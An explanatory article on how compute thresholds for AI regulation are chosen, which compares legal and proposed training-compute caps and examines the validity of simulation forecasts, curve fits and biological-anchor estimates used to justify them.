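# Validity of simulation models used to set AI safety or compute thresholds

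## What it means to base a safety threshold on a simulation

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. Engineers count these in FLOP (floating-point operations), where one FLOP is a single operation on decimal numbers, such as an addition or a multiplication. FLOPS, by contrast, is a speed, as *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) explains. It is the number of operations that hardware performs each second. Chips that together sustain 10¹⁸ FLOPS need 10⁷ seconds, or about 116 days, to perform 10²⁵ FLOP.

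A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a rule applies, such as a duty to report or a ban on training. *Beyond Training* (2026) notes that the EU's AI Act presumes that a model above 10²⁵ FLOP poses systemic risk. Compute is appealing as a measure largely for practical reasons. According to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), fairly authoritative methods for measuring it exist, developers can estimate it before they build the model, and whoever runs or monitors the data centres may be able to check it. But choosing the threshold also requires a view of what happens at amounts of compute that nobody has used yet.

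A trajectory simulation is a computer model that plays out the development of a technology or a society step by step from assumed rules. The program starts with a state of the world, such as today's stock of chips and researchers, applies rules for how that state changes over a month or a year, records the new state and repeats. Each run produces one path, which depends on the starting numbers. A prominent example in AI is researcher Tom Davidson's 2023 model, which simulates how AI that does part of the research speeds up later research. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the think tank RAND by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), lists the model's main inputs: how fast AI can replace human researchers, how fast hardware gets cheaper and how fast training gets more efficient. Other modellers simulate biological evolution, races between laboratories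 or entire civilisations.

### From a simulated path to a rule

The steps from a simulation to a rule are much the same whatever the model. The modeller simulates a path of AI capability. Someone then decides which level of capability on that path is dangerous, finds the training compute or date at which the path reaches it, applies a safety margin and writes the result into a rule. If the simulated path reaches the dangerous level in 2031, with a training run of 10²⁸ FLOP, a regulator who wants a tenfold margin caps training at 10²⁷ FLOP. An error at any of these steps affects the cap.

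The path itself can be wrong if its rules or starting numbers are wrong. Sarma and colleagues say these models are extremely sensitive to their inputs. For example, they say modest changes in the assumed efficiency of biology move the forecast by decades in Biological Anchors, Ajeya Cotra's 2020 model of when affordable computing power would match that of the human brain. They add that nobody has systematically replicated or stress-tested this model or Davidson's.

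Someone must also decide where danger begins on the scale a simulation uses, such as compute or research output, and that scale may be uneven. One widely used scale is the time horizon of the research non-profit METR. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the length of task, in hours of work by a human expert, at which an AI system succeeds half the time. The statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. They found that tasks barely get harder for AI as their length increases from 2 to 30 minutes, but get steadily harder outside that range. Increasing the time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The tasks also come mostly from software engineering,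 machine learning and cybersecurity, so a regulator worried about pathogens would need a different scale, or an argument that this one also applies to them.

Translating a capability into FLOP adds an error that grows with time. As training methods improve, later teams reach the same capability with less compute. Developers can also make a finished model more capable without more training compute by letting it reason for longer or make many attempts at a problem. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes the machine-learning researcher Sara Hooker, who calls the relationship between compute and risk "highly uncertain and rapidly changing". A rule that sets a date avoids this translation, but it depends on money and chips arriving as fast as they did in the simulation.

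Whether a tenfold margin is large enough depends on the errors it has to absorb. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), a recent model of AI-driven progress, estimates that efficiency on a fixed set of tasks grows by 0.92 a year on a logarithmic scale (range 0.42 to 2.02), or about 2.5-fold a year (range 1.5-fold to 7.5-fold). If training efficiency rose at those rates, a tenfold margin would last two and a half years at the central value, five and a half at the low end and about fourteen months at the high end. Widening the margin also has a drawback. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) put the frontier of AI at 10²⁵ FLOP and described a limit ten times lower as the most cautious option, but one that could create needless regulatory burden.

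Finally, the rule changes the behaviour that the modeller simulated. Sarma and colleagues point out that forecasts shape what they predict, and that limits on inputs give developers a reason to game them. A laboratory that may not exceed 10²⁷ FLOP will put more effort into using that compute efficiently. If the modeller ran the simulation without the cap, the regulator derived the cap from a path that AI development will no longer follow.

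### Possibility, projection and guarantee

People use simulations to show that something could happen, to project what will happen, and to guarantee that something will not happen. Each use needs different evidence, and much confusion comes from treating a result that is adequate for one use as adequate for another.

One run can be enough to show that an outcome is possible. If a simulation with defensible rules contains a run in which AI research speeds up tenfold within a year, then those rules allow such a speedup, and anyone who calls it impossible has to say which rule is wrong. To make a projection, the modeller must also know how likely that run is compared with all the others. Weather forecasters find this out by checking thousands of forecasts against the next day's weather. Nobody can do the same for forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Sarma and colleagues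 define as AI able to do most economically valuable work at human level or above, because AGI has not arrived.

A guarantee is harder still to support. "No catastrophe happens as long as training stays below 10²⁷ FLOP" is a safety bound, a claim about every future in which the cap holds and which nobody has ruled out, so a single counterexample refutes it. The modeller can search for counterexamples by running the simulation many times. Suppose 1,000 runs, with inputs spread over their plausible ranges, all end without disaster. If the true risk were 0.3 percent per run, this would still happen one time in twenty, so the runs can rule out only risks above roughly 0.3 percent. They can do so only for futures that obey the model's equations. If there is a one in ten chance that the equations have the wrong form, and the risk is 20 percent if they do, that possibility adds 2 percentage points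 of risk. This is several times what the simulation could detect, and more runs would not reduce it.

The direction of an error also matters more for a safety bound than for a planning projection. A projection that is off by a factor of three can still help with planning, but a bound that is off by that much on the unsafe side does not provide the protection it was set to provide. Sarma and colleagues advise planners to use forecasts to structure scenarios rather than as point estimates, which suits planning but is little help to anyone who needs a cap. Still, a regulator has to choose some number, and a simulation at least makes the assumptions behind the choice visible. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* similarly defends compute thresholds as a pragmatic proxy for risk, because tests of dangerous capabilities miss failures that nobody has thought of.

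### What testing can establish

Modellers distinguish between verification, calibration and validation. Verification means checking that the code solves the intended equations. Calibration means choosing the model's parameters, the numbers that set how strongly one thing affects another, so that it reproduces known or assumed values. Validation means testing the model against observations that nobody used to build or calibrate it. If a modeller calibrates a takeoff model to AI progress up to 2025, its match with that progress does not validate it. Comparing its predictions with progress in 2026 would test it. In *The Reliability of Computer Predictions*, a paper on simulations of physical events, Babuška and Oden (2006) argue that engineers can verify simulations with high confidence and that validation is the bottleneck.

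Parameter uncertainty is doubt about a model's inputs. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, for instance, puts the share of growth in time horizons that comes from better software at 0.46, with a range from 0.31 to 0.71. In a sensitivity analysis, a modeller varies such a number across its range to see how much the output changes. Structural uncertainty is doubt about the form of the equations, such as whether growth feeds on itself indefinitely or slows as it nears a ceiling. Varying the parameters covers this only if the modeller has built the alternative into the model.

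Researchers have long disagreed about how far models can be validated. *Testing ecological models* (Rykiel, 1996) reports that some ecologists considered validation essential and others thought it impossible. *Verification, validation, and confirmation of numerical models in the earth sciences* (Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz, 1994) makes the best-known case that it is impossible. At the time, government agencies were relying on models of groundwater and rock chemistry to judge whether a nuclear-waste site at Yucca Mountain, Nevada, would stay safe. Oreskes and her colleagues objected to claims that anyone had "verified" or "validated" such models, which they took to mean proving the models true.

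Their argument starts from the difference between closed and open systems. A mathematical proof is closed because everything that bears on it is on the page. Natural systems are open, since measurements are incomplete and factors missing from the model can affect the outcome. If a model's output disagrees with observation, something is wrong, though it may be unclear what. Agreement is in one way harder to interpret, because several different models can produce the same output, and two errors inside one model can cancel unnoticed. A match therefore only partly confirms a model. Concluding from it that the model is true is a fallacy, like inferring that it is raining because a friend who promised to stay home if it rained is at home.

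Oreskes and colleagues especially criticise a common procedure in hydrology, in which modellers split their data in two, tune the model on one half and "verify" it on the other. Typically the second comparison goes badly and the modellers tune again, which makes the second half calibration data as well. A model that matches the past well may also fail to predict the future, because small errors in the inputs can grow and conditions can change. A review that Oreskes and colleagues cite compared five models' forecasts with what later happened and found that none had predicted accurately. Where public safety is at stake, they put the burden on the modeller to show how closely the model corresponds to the world and where that correspondence ends.

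The philosopher of science Wendy Parker agrees that nobody can prove such a model true. She thinks the test should be whether it is adequate for a stated purpose when particular users apply it in a particular way, rather than whether it is true. Modellers simplify on purpose, so everyone knows from the start that a model is false in places. Calling it "confirmed" because some output fits the data also encourages people to trust its other outputs. Forecasters may, for example, need a storm-surge model to predict whether the sea will pass a hazardous level at certain points on the coast within 48 hours. If it nearly always gets that right in normal use, it is adequate for that purpose, whatever else it gets wrong.

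This standard is easier for models to meet than that of Oreskes and colleagues, though how much easier depends on the purpose. Forecasters can test a storm surge model against many storms. Repeated reactor leaks would be unacceptable, so evaluators test a leak model on other materials in other places and then have to argue that those cases are similar enough. If they cannot determine whether a model predicts accurately, Parker suggests asking whether it can serve a less demanding purpose, such as showing what might happen. A simulation of AI progress may well be adequate for that. Setting a safety bound is the most demanding purpose, and nobody can repeatedly observe the event the bound is meant to exclude.

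Parker (2024), in *Model Evaluation*, lists further obstacles, including scarce observations and models too opaque to inspect. Wallis (2026), in *A challenge for adequacy-for-purpose views of data modeling*, adds one from microbiome research. Adequacy for purpose can stop being a good test when the people who produce data are separate from the people who use them. Wallis writes about models of data, but the worry also applies to thresholds, because a researcher may build a simulation to explore assumptions and a legislator may later take a number from it for a law.

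### Two curves with the same beginning

A small calculation shows how much a result can depend on the form of an equation. Suppose one quantity starts at 1 and doubles at every step, reaching 2ᵗ after t steps. Another starts at 1 with the same underlying growth rate but slows as it approaches a ceiling of 1,000. This second quantity follows logistic growth and reaches 1,000 / (1 + 999/2ᵗ) after t steps.

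| Step | Exponential | Logistic, ceiling 1,000 | Shortfall of the logistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 7.94 | 0.7% |
| 5 | 32 | 31.0 | 3% |
| 7 | 128 | 114 | 11% |
| 10 | 1,024 | 506 | 51% |
| 12 | 4,096 | 804 | 80% |

An observer at step 3 whose measurements are accurate to 1 percent cannot tell the curves apart. If danger begins at 900, the exponential reaches it just before step 10 and the logistic just after step 13. If danger begins at 2,000, the exponential reaches it at about step 11 and the logistic never does, so a cap is needed under one model but not the other. The observer also cannot determine the logistic's ceiling from the early data, because its value at step 3 is 7.94 with a ceiling of 1,000 and 7.99 with a ceiling of 10,000.

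There is a dispute of this kind over METR's time horizons, to which METR fits an exponential. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) fits a logistic curve to the horizons of 15 leading models and finds that growth had already peaked, in June 2025. The paper also presents a model with separate logistic curves for basic ability and for reasoning. That model's forecast stays close to METR's until about July 2026 and then flattens, while METR's keeps climbing. On the existing data, the single logistic had a squared error of 27, against 340 for the exponential. Ge and colleagues warn that this comparison is unfair because METR had fitted the logarithm of the horizon, and they say that data alone cannot rule out either view.

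The curve with the smaller error made the worse forecast. In May 2026, *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* put it first in a list of failed predictions that growth was about to level off, ahead of years of such forecasts for solar power. METR reports no evidence of a slowdown and explains that logistic fits mislead because the left side of a logistic looks like an exponential, so small differences in the data lead to very different ceilings.

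Better data would not necessarily make a plateau predictable. In *Predictability*, Castro, Ares and colleagues (2020) found that nobody can calculate the turning point of an epidemic, which also begins with exponential growth, with certainty before it comes, even from error-free synthetic data. Predicting held-back data is a fairer test of a curve than fitting all the data. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* compares candidate curves this way and finds strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures of capability. This is proper validation, and it counts against an early plateau, but it cannot test predictions beyond the existing data, where a cap on future training has to hold. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fits four reasonable models to METR's newer data about equally well, and they nearly coincide over the past but diverge strongly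 in the future. Ruling out one low ceiling does not rule out higher ones, or the possibility that there is none within reach.

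## Training-compute caps and how their numbers were chosen

Legislators and campaigners have set compute thresholds at round powers of ten, and some explained their choice in much more detail than others. The thresholds that governments have adopted so far did not come from a simulation or a fitted curve. Laws have mostly imposed reporting, testing and security duties on developers who cross a threshold, whereas several proposed international agreements would forbid training runs above it.

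### Thresholds in law

The EU AI Act sets a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP for general-purpose models. A developer whose model passes it must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and secure the model and its hardware (Heim and Koessler, *Training Compute Thresholds*, 2024). These duties began in August 2025. The EU's AI Office can raise or lower the threshold, according to *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025).

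The usual threshold in the United States is 10²⁶ operations of training compute. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, signed in October 2023, required companies to tell the government about models above that threshold, describe how they protected the models' weights (the learned numbers needed to run a model), and share the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The AI Diffusion Framework, an export rule issued in the last days of the Biden administration, also used 10²⁶ to define "controlled models", but the Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule. California's SB 53 still uses the threshold, requiring developers of models above it to publish safety information and report critical safety incidents to the state.

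Neither the Act nor the order contains a calculation that ties its number to a level of danger. The EU's threshold covered the few largest models of the time, and the American one covered the next generation. Kumar and Manning count four models above 10²⁵ FLOP at the end of 2023, the largest of them Google's Gemini Ultra at about 5 × 10²⁵. No model reached 10²⁶ until xAI's Grok-3 in February 2025, according to Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025). Such thresholds are a sensible way to decide which developers to look at first, but they reflect the size of the models being built more than the harm those models could do.

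These legal thresholds trigger further checks, so errors in either direction are tolerable, whereas a safety bound has no later checks to catch its errors. If a harmless model falls above a legal threshold, its developer does some needless testing. If a dangerous model falls below it, a regulator may still learn of the model in another way.

### Bans in international proposals

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements on AI, four of which include a compute threshold. The strictest of the four comes from the technical governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence until someone can build it safely. The other three are *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, *A Narrow Path* (Miotti and colleagues, 2025) and *Keep the Future Human*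 (Aguirre, 2025).

| Proposal | Ban on training above | Licence or monitoring above | Rules on the size of a computing cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²² FLOP (monitoring) | Monitoring above 16 H100 chips |
| *Toward a Global Regime* | 10²⁵ FLOP | – | – |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP (licence) | Licence above 10¹⁷ FLOPS, ban above 10¹⁹ |
| *Keep the Future Human* | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP (licence) | Licence above 10¹⁸ FLOPS, ban above 10²⁰ |

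Under *A Narrow Path*, the speed limit would usually stop developers well before the limit on total compute. A cluster running at 10¹⁹ FLOPS needs 10⁸ seconds, or a little over three years, to perform 10²⁷ FLOP, and few developers would train one model for that long. *Keep the Future Human* allows 10²⁰ FLOPS, at which the same run takes 116 days.

A ban at 10²⁷ FLOP would leave nearly every model released by 2025 legal, but MIRI's ban would forbid anyone to repeat the training of DeepSeek-R1 (about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP) or OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B (about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP).

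### MIRI's case for 10²⁴

MIRI published the fullest explanation of how a training-compute cap was chosen. Its team would prefer to limit capabilities directly, but developers learn what a model can do only after training it, which may be too late. They can calculate the training compute in advance.

MIRI says outright that nobody knows how much compute it takes to train a superintelligence, an automated AI researcher or any other dangerous system. It gives two reasons why scaling laws, which are equations fitted to past training runs, can't provide the answer. First, they relate training compute to loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Loss means little by itself, so someone would have to connect it to real abilities, for instance through benchmarks, and it is hard to show that a benchmark reflects real work. Second, scaling laws assume fixed algorithms and data quality, and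 both are improving rapidly. MIRI adds that solid predictions might become possible if a halt really did stop that improvement, in which case the cap would be easier to calculate after it took effect than before.

MIRI argues from caution instead, comparing the situation to driving in fog toward a cliff at an unknown distance, where the driver should brake. It thinks the danger may be close, since AI companies have said they cannot rule out that their models substantially help novices develop biological or chemical weapons, and AI has begun to speed up AI research. It therefore wants a cap far below the compute used to train the largest current models, which it considers not yet dangerous in the relevant sense. A training run at 10²⁴ FLOP costs around a million dollars. The monitoring threshold of 10²² FLOP is high enough that hobbyists will not cross it by accident.

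This argument supports a low cap better than it supports 10²⁴ in particular. Someone equally cautious could defend 10²³, and someone a little less cautious could defend 10²⁵. MIRI says it is not tied to the exact figures, and it calls the cap a gamble that 10²⁴ FLOP is too little to train a superintelligence with the algorithms and data available when the agreement starts. MIRI is also betting that illicit research after that date will not bring the requirement below 10²². To reduce the risk that these bets fail, the agreement would restrict research on algorithms, and inspectors would check that monitored runs use only methods from before the agreement.

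One reader of MIRI's explanation objected that the cap is far below anything regulators now treat as a systemic risk, and suggested that political feasibility rather than safety analysis had determined the legal thresholds. The MIRI author who replied agreed. Another reader objected that 10²⁰ FLOP, which a single Nvidia H100 can perform in about a day, might be enough for a superintelligence. No inspectorate could enforce a cap that low, so this reader wanted a plan that does not depend on a cap.

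A cap of 10²⁴ FLOP is already hard to enforce. Koopmanschap and Barten report that satellites reliably find data centres that draw more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s. A cluster of 100 H100s fits in a 12-metre shipping container with no noticeable cooling equipment outside. Each chip performs roughly 10¹⁵ FLOP per second at its full rated speed, so the cluster could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about four months, or somewhat longer at real training speeds. It would need more than 300 years to reach 10²⁷. A lower cap forbids a larger number of dangerous systems but is easier to break in secret. MIRI acknowledges that higher thresholds are easier to monitor but says it chose not to weigh this heavily.

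### A forecast of how many models will cross each threshold

Kumar and Manning use a simulation to estimate how many models a threshold will cover, not how dangerous those models will be. They first project the world's total AI compute. Training compute in their data grew 6.3-fold a year from 2017 to 2023, while another researcher's more detailed forecast puts growth in AI compute at 3.4-fold a year. They give the forecast three times as much weight as the historical rate and arrive at 4.1-fold. They then assume that 40 percent of this compute goes to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30 percent in 2027 and 2028.

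The simulation next divides the training compute among models of different sizes, following the pattern in Epoch AI's database of notable models. In 2023, about 90 percent of training compute went to models within a factor of ten of the largest. The largest run's share has varied a lot from year to year, so the simulation varies it from 5 to 50 percent. It draws models of each size until the compute for that size runs out, counts how many exceed each threshold, and repeats this 1,000 times with different inputs.

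| Threshold | Models above it by the end of 2026 | By the end of 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 77 (51 to 119) | 165 (103 to 306) |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 24 (12 to 38) | 81 (45 to 148) |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 2 (0 to 5) | 27 (9 to 56) |
| 10²⁸ FLOP | 0 | 3 (0 to 8) |

The table gives the median of the runs and, in brackets, the range that contains 90 percent of them. The number of new models above a fixed threshold also rises every year, so a regulator with a constant staff would fall further behind.

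Kumar and Manning checked the simulation by running it for 2020 to 2023, and every actual count fell within its 90 percent range. But they had fitted it to data from 2017 to 2023, so this tests the calibration and does not validate the forecast. A better test is 2024, which they left out of the fit. The simulation gives 23 models above 10²⁵ FLOP at the end of that year, close to the 24 that Epoch AI had found, although Kumar and Manning had entered the size of the year's largest model by hand.

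Epoch AI separately forecast about 30 notable models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027, with 10 in a conservative scenario and 80 in an aggressive one. The figure of about 30 is close to Kumar and Manning's 24, but both forecasts draw on the same database, so they would share any error in it. The database omits many smaller models, so its counts for low thresholds are too low. It also relies on outside estimates when developers don't disclose their training compute, and these may be too high for some of the largest models. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, said in December 2026 that outsiders generally overestimate the compute behind its Claude models, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs，近期 AI 能力提升相比算力更依赖于算法改进*.

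A regulator can keep its workload steady by tying the threshold to the largest training run so far. If the rule covers every model within a factor of ten of that run, Kumar and Manning project a median of 14 to 16 new covered models a year from 2025 to 2028. They note that the rule's merit depends on whether risk comes from the absolute amount of compute or from being near the frontier. The rule would be useless as a safety bound, because the limit would rise whenever someone trained a larger model.

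### How a fixed cap loosens

If algorithmic efficiency, the amount of capability that a given amount of training compute buys, grows by a factor g each year, then after t years a cap of C permits what C × gᵗ would buy today. For MIRI's cap of 10²⁴ FLOP this gives:

| Years from now | Efficiency grows threefold a year | Efficiency grows sixfold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 × 10²⁴ | 6 × 10²⁴ |
| 2 | 9 × 10²⁴ | 3.6 × 10²⁵ |
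| 3 | 2.7 × 10²⁵ | 2.2 × 10²⁶ |
| 4 | 8.1 × 10²⁵ | 1.3 × 10²⁷ |

The strictest ban in the international proposals sets a threshold a thousand times lower than the loosest. Efficiency gains would offset that difference in a little over six years at the threefold annual rate and in less than four at the sixfold rate. To hold permitted capability constant, a regulator would have to lower a 10²⁴ cap within two years to 1.1 × 10²³ at the threefold rate, or to 2.8 × 10²² at the sixfold rate. Inspectors would then have to find much smaller clusters.

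MIRI expects an agreement like its own to take effect in one to two years. By the end of that period, even at the threefold rate of efficiency gains, a training run at the cap would produce a more capable model than DeepSeek-R1's 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP could when MIRI made the comparison. The restrictions on research should slow further gains after that, if inspectors can enforce them.

MIRI uses the threefold figure, which Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 from how well language models predict text. Ho and colleagues later estimated about sixfold in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025), which places models evaluated on different tests on a single capability scale. Part of the gap may arise because test scores also reflect training after the main run, while text prediction largely does not. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* gives a range that includes both estimates.

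The true drift at 10²⁴ FLOP may be slower than these rates imply. Many improvements help large training runs more than small ones, as Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* In an example with invented numbers, he supposes that mixture of experts, a design that uses only part of the model for each piece of text, improves efficiency 1.1-fold at 10²⁰ FLOP and fourfold at 10²⁵. Developers under a low cap would therefore miss some of the gains that researchers measure at the frontier.

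However, progress may be speeding up. METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and thought that much of the speedup came from AI itself, according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. This makes it risky to assume that g will stay at its past value for the life of a treaty, although the estimate can't be converted directly into a new value of g because capability also depends on compute.

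The most telling evidence on existing thresholds is a statement by Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 used less than 10²⁶ FLOP (Radar Digital, *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*, 2026). McCandlish added that these included some models that advanced the frontier of AI, and that some had used far less. Anthropic did not publish a figure for each model, so nobody can calculate an efficiency rate. But no model had reached 10²⁶ FLOP in 2023, and in 2026 a leading developer was still advancing the frontier with some models that used less than that.

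### Operations that a training cap leaves out

A training cap counts the operations that produce a model but not those the model performs in use. For each token (a word or part of one) it generates, a language model performs about two operations per weight used. With 100 billion weights in use, that is 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token, so a million-token chain of reasoning takes 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. A laboratory could have the model attempt one problem a thousand times in this way for 2 × 10²⁰ FLOP, or 0.02 percent of a training run at MIRI's cap. A training cap does not prevent this, but a limit on cluster speed would at least restrict how many such problems a laboratory could work on at once, provided that it applied to every use of the chips.

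Rules also differ on what counts as training. In pre-training, the long main run, a model learns to predict text. Developers then improve it by fine-tuning it on selected examples and by reinforcement learning, which rewards it for good results on tasks. Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pre-training. In 2024 fine-tuning usually added about 1 percent to a model's compute, and 14 percent in the largest ordinary case they knew of. Many companies also fine-tune the same model repeatedly, which makes the total hard to track. Yet they cited estimates that such improvements can raise capability as much as using five to twenty times more training compute would.

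The AI Act's explanatory text and SB 53 both count fine-tuning towards total training compute, and MIRI proposes a separate ban on further training above 10²³ FLOP. More recent figures, from a debate about loss, support including fine-tuning. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), proposes using loss as a common measure of progress and a basis for shared safety standards. Developers would agree on limits that none of them would cross until they could monitor and understand AI behaviour well enough. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* reports Kaplan's reply, which compares the loss of several OpenAI models with their scores on a capability index.

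| Model | Loss after pre-training (lower is better) | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 are almost identical after pre-training, and nearly all of the 15-point gap between them comes from later training and from reasoning at length before answering. A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, even though o3 is more capable. A compute cap that counted only pre-training would have the same problem.

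Unlike a compute cap, a limit on loss does not loosen when a developer finds a more efficient way to pre-train, because the developer then reaches the limit with less compute. For this reason, a METR employee writing in a personal capacity called the measure much better than compute alone, in a comment quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. According to Mint's *Explained*, Pachocki himself lists problems including that the measure leaves out the contribution of reasoning and that laboratories using different data are hard to compare. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, values loss as a research tool but sees several drawbacks in basing a limit on it. He would combine capability tests on finished models with other checks, including outside auditors who work inside the companies.

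### Is compute a good enough measure of risk?

Sara Hooker argued in 2024 that training compute is a questionable proxy for risk and that thresholds based on it may quickly become obsolete. Heim and Koessler answered that she had raised some relevant problems but misdescribed the existing rules and neglected what thresholds are for. They want regulators to use compute as an initial filter to pick out models for closer examination, then choose safeguards based on tests of what each model can do. They would allow precautionary safeguards on the basis of compute alone, as long as the developer can drop them if they prove unnecessary.

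They concede to Hooker that some models trained with little compute may be dangerous, that some trained with a lot may be harmless, and that rising efficiency further weakens the link between compute and risk. They still defend compute as a first filter for practical reasons. Capability tests and risk estimates track danger better, but they come too late or are too hard to carry out at that stage. Compute is also hard to game, because a developer who uses less of it generally gets a weaker model.

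Much of Hooker's criticism therefore applies to bans, which Heim and Koessler do not defend. Her warning about obsolescence also applies to filters, and it has held up well. Heim and Koessler expected the link between a threshold and risk to weaken gradually, giving regulators time to adjust. Within about three years of the American order, McCandlish said that a threshold of 10²⁶ alone could miss highly capable models. For example, he said, the rules did not cover an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, because they relied on that number. Anthropic had supported 10²⁶ in SB 53 as a starting point, but since June 2026 it has recommended 10²⁵ for large developers.

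David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, opposes the lower number, 10²⁵ FLOP. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reports that in October 2026 he criticised a draft federal bill that uses this threshold, which he said Anthropic had written, and warned that the bill would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley. He later argued that the costs would fall on smaller developers and give richer laboratories an advantage. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) gives his estimate that leading models use about 10²⁷ FLOP, a hundred times the proposed threshold.

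Kumar and Manning forecast that a threshold of 10²⁵ will cover about three times as many models as one of 10²⁶ at the end of 2026, and about twice as many at the end of 2028. That supports Sacks's claim that the lower threshold reaches many more models, though the forecast counts models, not companies, and a bill can exempt small firms whatever its threshold. Sacks's estimate of 10²⁷ is also hard to reconcile with Anthropic's figures. If both are right, leading laboratories differ more than tenfold in the compute they need for frontier models. No single threshold could then treat them alike, and one high enough to exempt the startups would miss the most efficient leading laboratories. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most developers, because the company believes it trains more efficiently than they do.

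Experts were split over compute thresholds well before this dispute. In autumn 2024, Schuett, Choi and colleagues asked 379 specialists in AI research and policy how far they agreed with 98 statements, and 166 took part (*Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, 2025). Some participants liked that compute is easy to measure and that outsiders can verify it. Others thought that developers could game such thresholds or that they would soon stop working. Participants widely agreed that nobody should use compute alone to decide whether a system poses an unacceptable risk, which is what an outright ban on large training runs does. The survey had no direct question on whether thresholds are a good idea, so its results may overstate support for them. Participants generally wanted whoever sets a threshold to justify it, but disagreed on what would count as a justification.

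## Re-running evolution as an upper limit on the compute needed

MIRI chose its cap without an estimate of how much compute a dangerous system needs. The best-known related estimate is in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020), usually called the biological anchors report. It estimates how much compute 2020 algorithms would need to train a "transformative" model, meaning one that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Nobody could measure this, so Cotra derived six estimates from biology, called anchors, and gave each a probability of being the right guide.

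| Anchor | Starting point | Median estimate | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Computation in one human brain from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ FLOP | 5% |
| Short horizon | A roughly brain-sized network that gets feedback within seconds or minutes | 10³¹ FLOP | 20% |
| Genome | A network with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 3 × 10³³ FLOP | 10% |
| Medium horizon | A roughly brain-sized network that gets feedback after hours or days | 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP | 30% |
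| Long horizon | The same, with feedback after about a year | 10³⁸ FLOP | 15% |
| Evolution | Computation in all animal brains since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ FLOP | 10% |

The remaining 10 percent covers the possibility that even the evolution anchor is too low. People have used that anchor as an upper limit. Natural selection produced human intelligence, so the compute needed to repeat the process should be enough to produce something comparable. The roboticist Hans Moravec had already argued in 1976 that evolved intelligence shows that engineers can build it, just as birds had shown that flight was possible.

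### The arithmetic

Animals with neurons appeared about 600 million years ago, which Cotra rounds to 10¹⁶ seconds. The typical animal over that time was something like a nematode, a tiny worm whose nervous system performs perhaps 10⁴ FLOP per second. About 10²¹ such animals were alive at any moment.

10¹⁶ seconds × 10²¹ animals × 10⁴ FLOP per second = 10⁴¹ FLOP

Large brains hardly change the total. Seven billion humans at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second each would add 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP per second to the worms' 10²⁵, and there were no humans for nearly all of this period.

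The duration is probably right to within a factor of three, and estimates of the number of nematodes run from 10²⁰ to 10²². The operations per second are far less certain, because nobody knows how much of a neuron's behaviour a simulation has to reproduce. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, counted neurons instead of animals. By their estimate insects have about 10²⁴ at any one time, and a further factor of ten for all other animals brings the total to 10²⁵. They then listed what it costs to simulate one neuron at different levels of detail. Over a billion years, their figures give these totals:

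| Model of a neuron | FLOP per second per neuron | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract model of whole groups of neurons | 1 to 10 | 3 × 10⁴¹ to 3 × 10⁴² FLOP |
| Very simple single neuron | 1,000 | 3 × 10⁴⁴ FLOP |
| Realistic electrical behaviour | 1.2 million | 4 × 10⁴⁷ FLOP |
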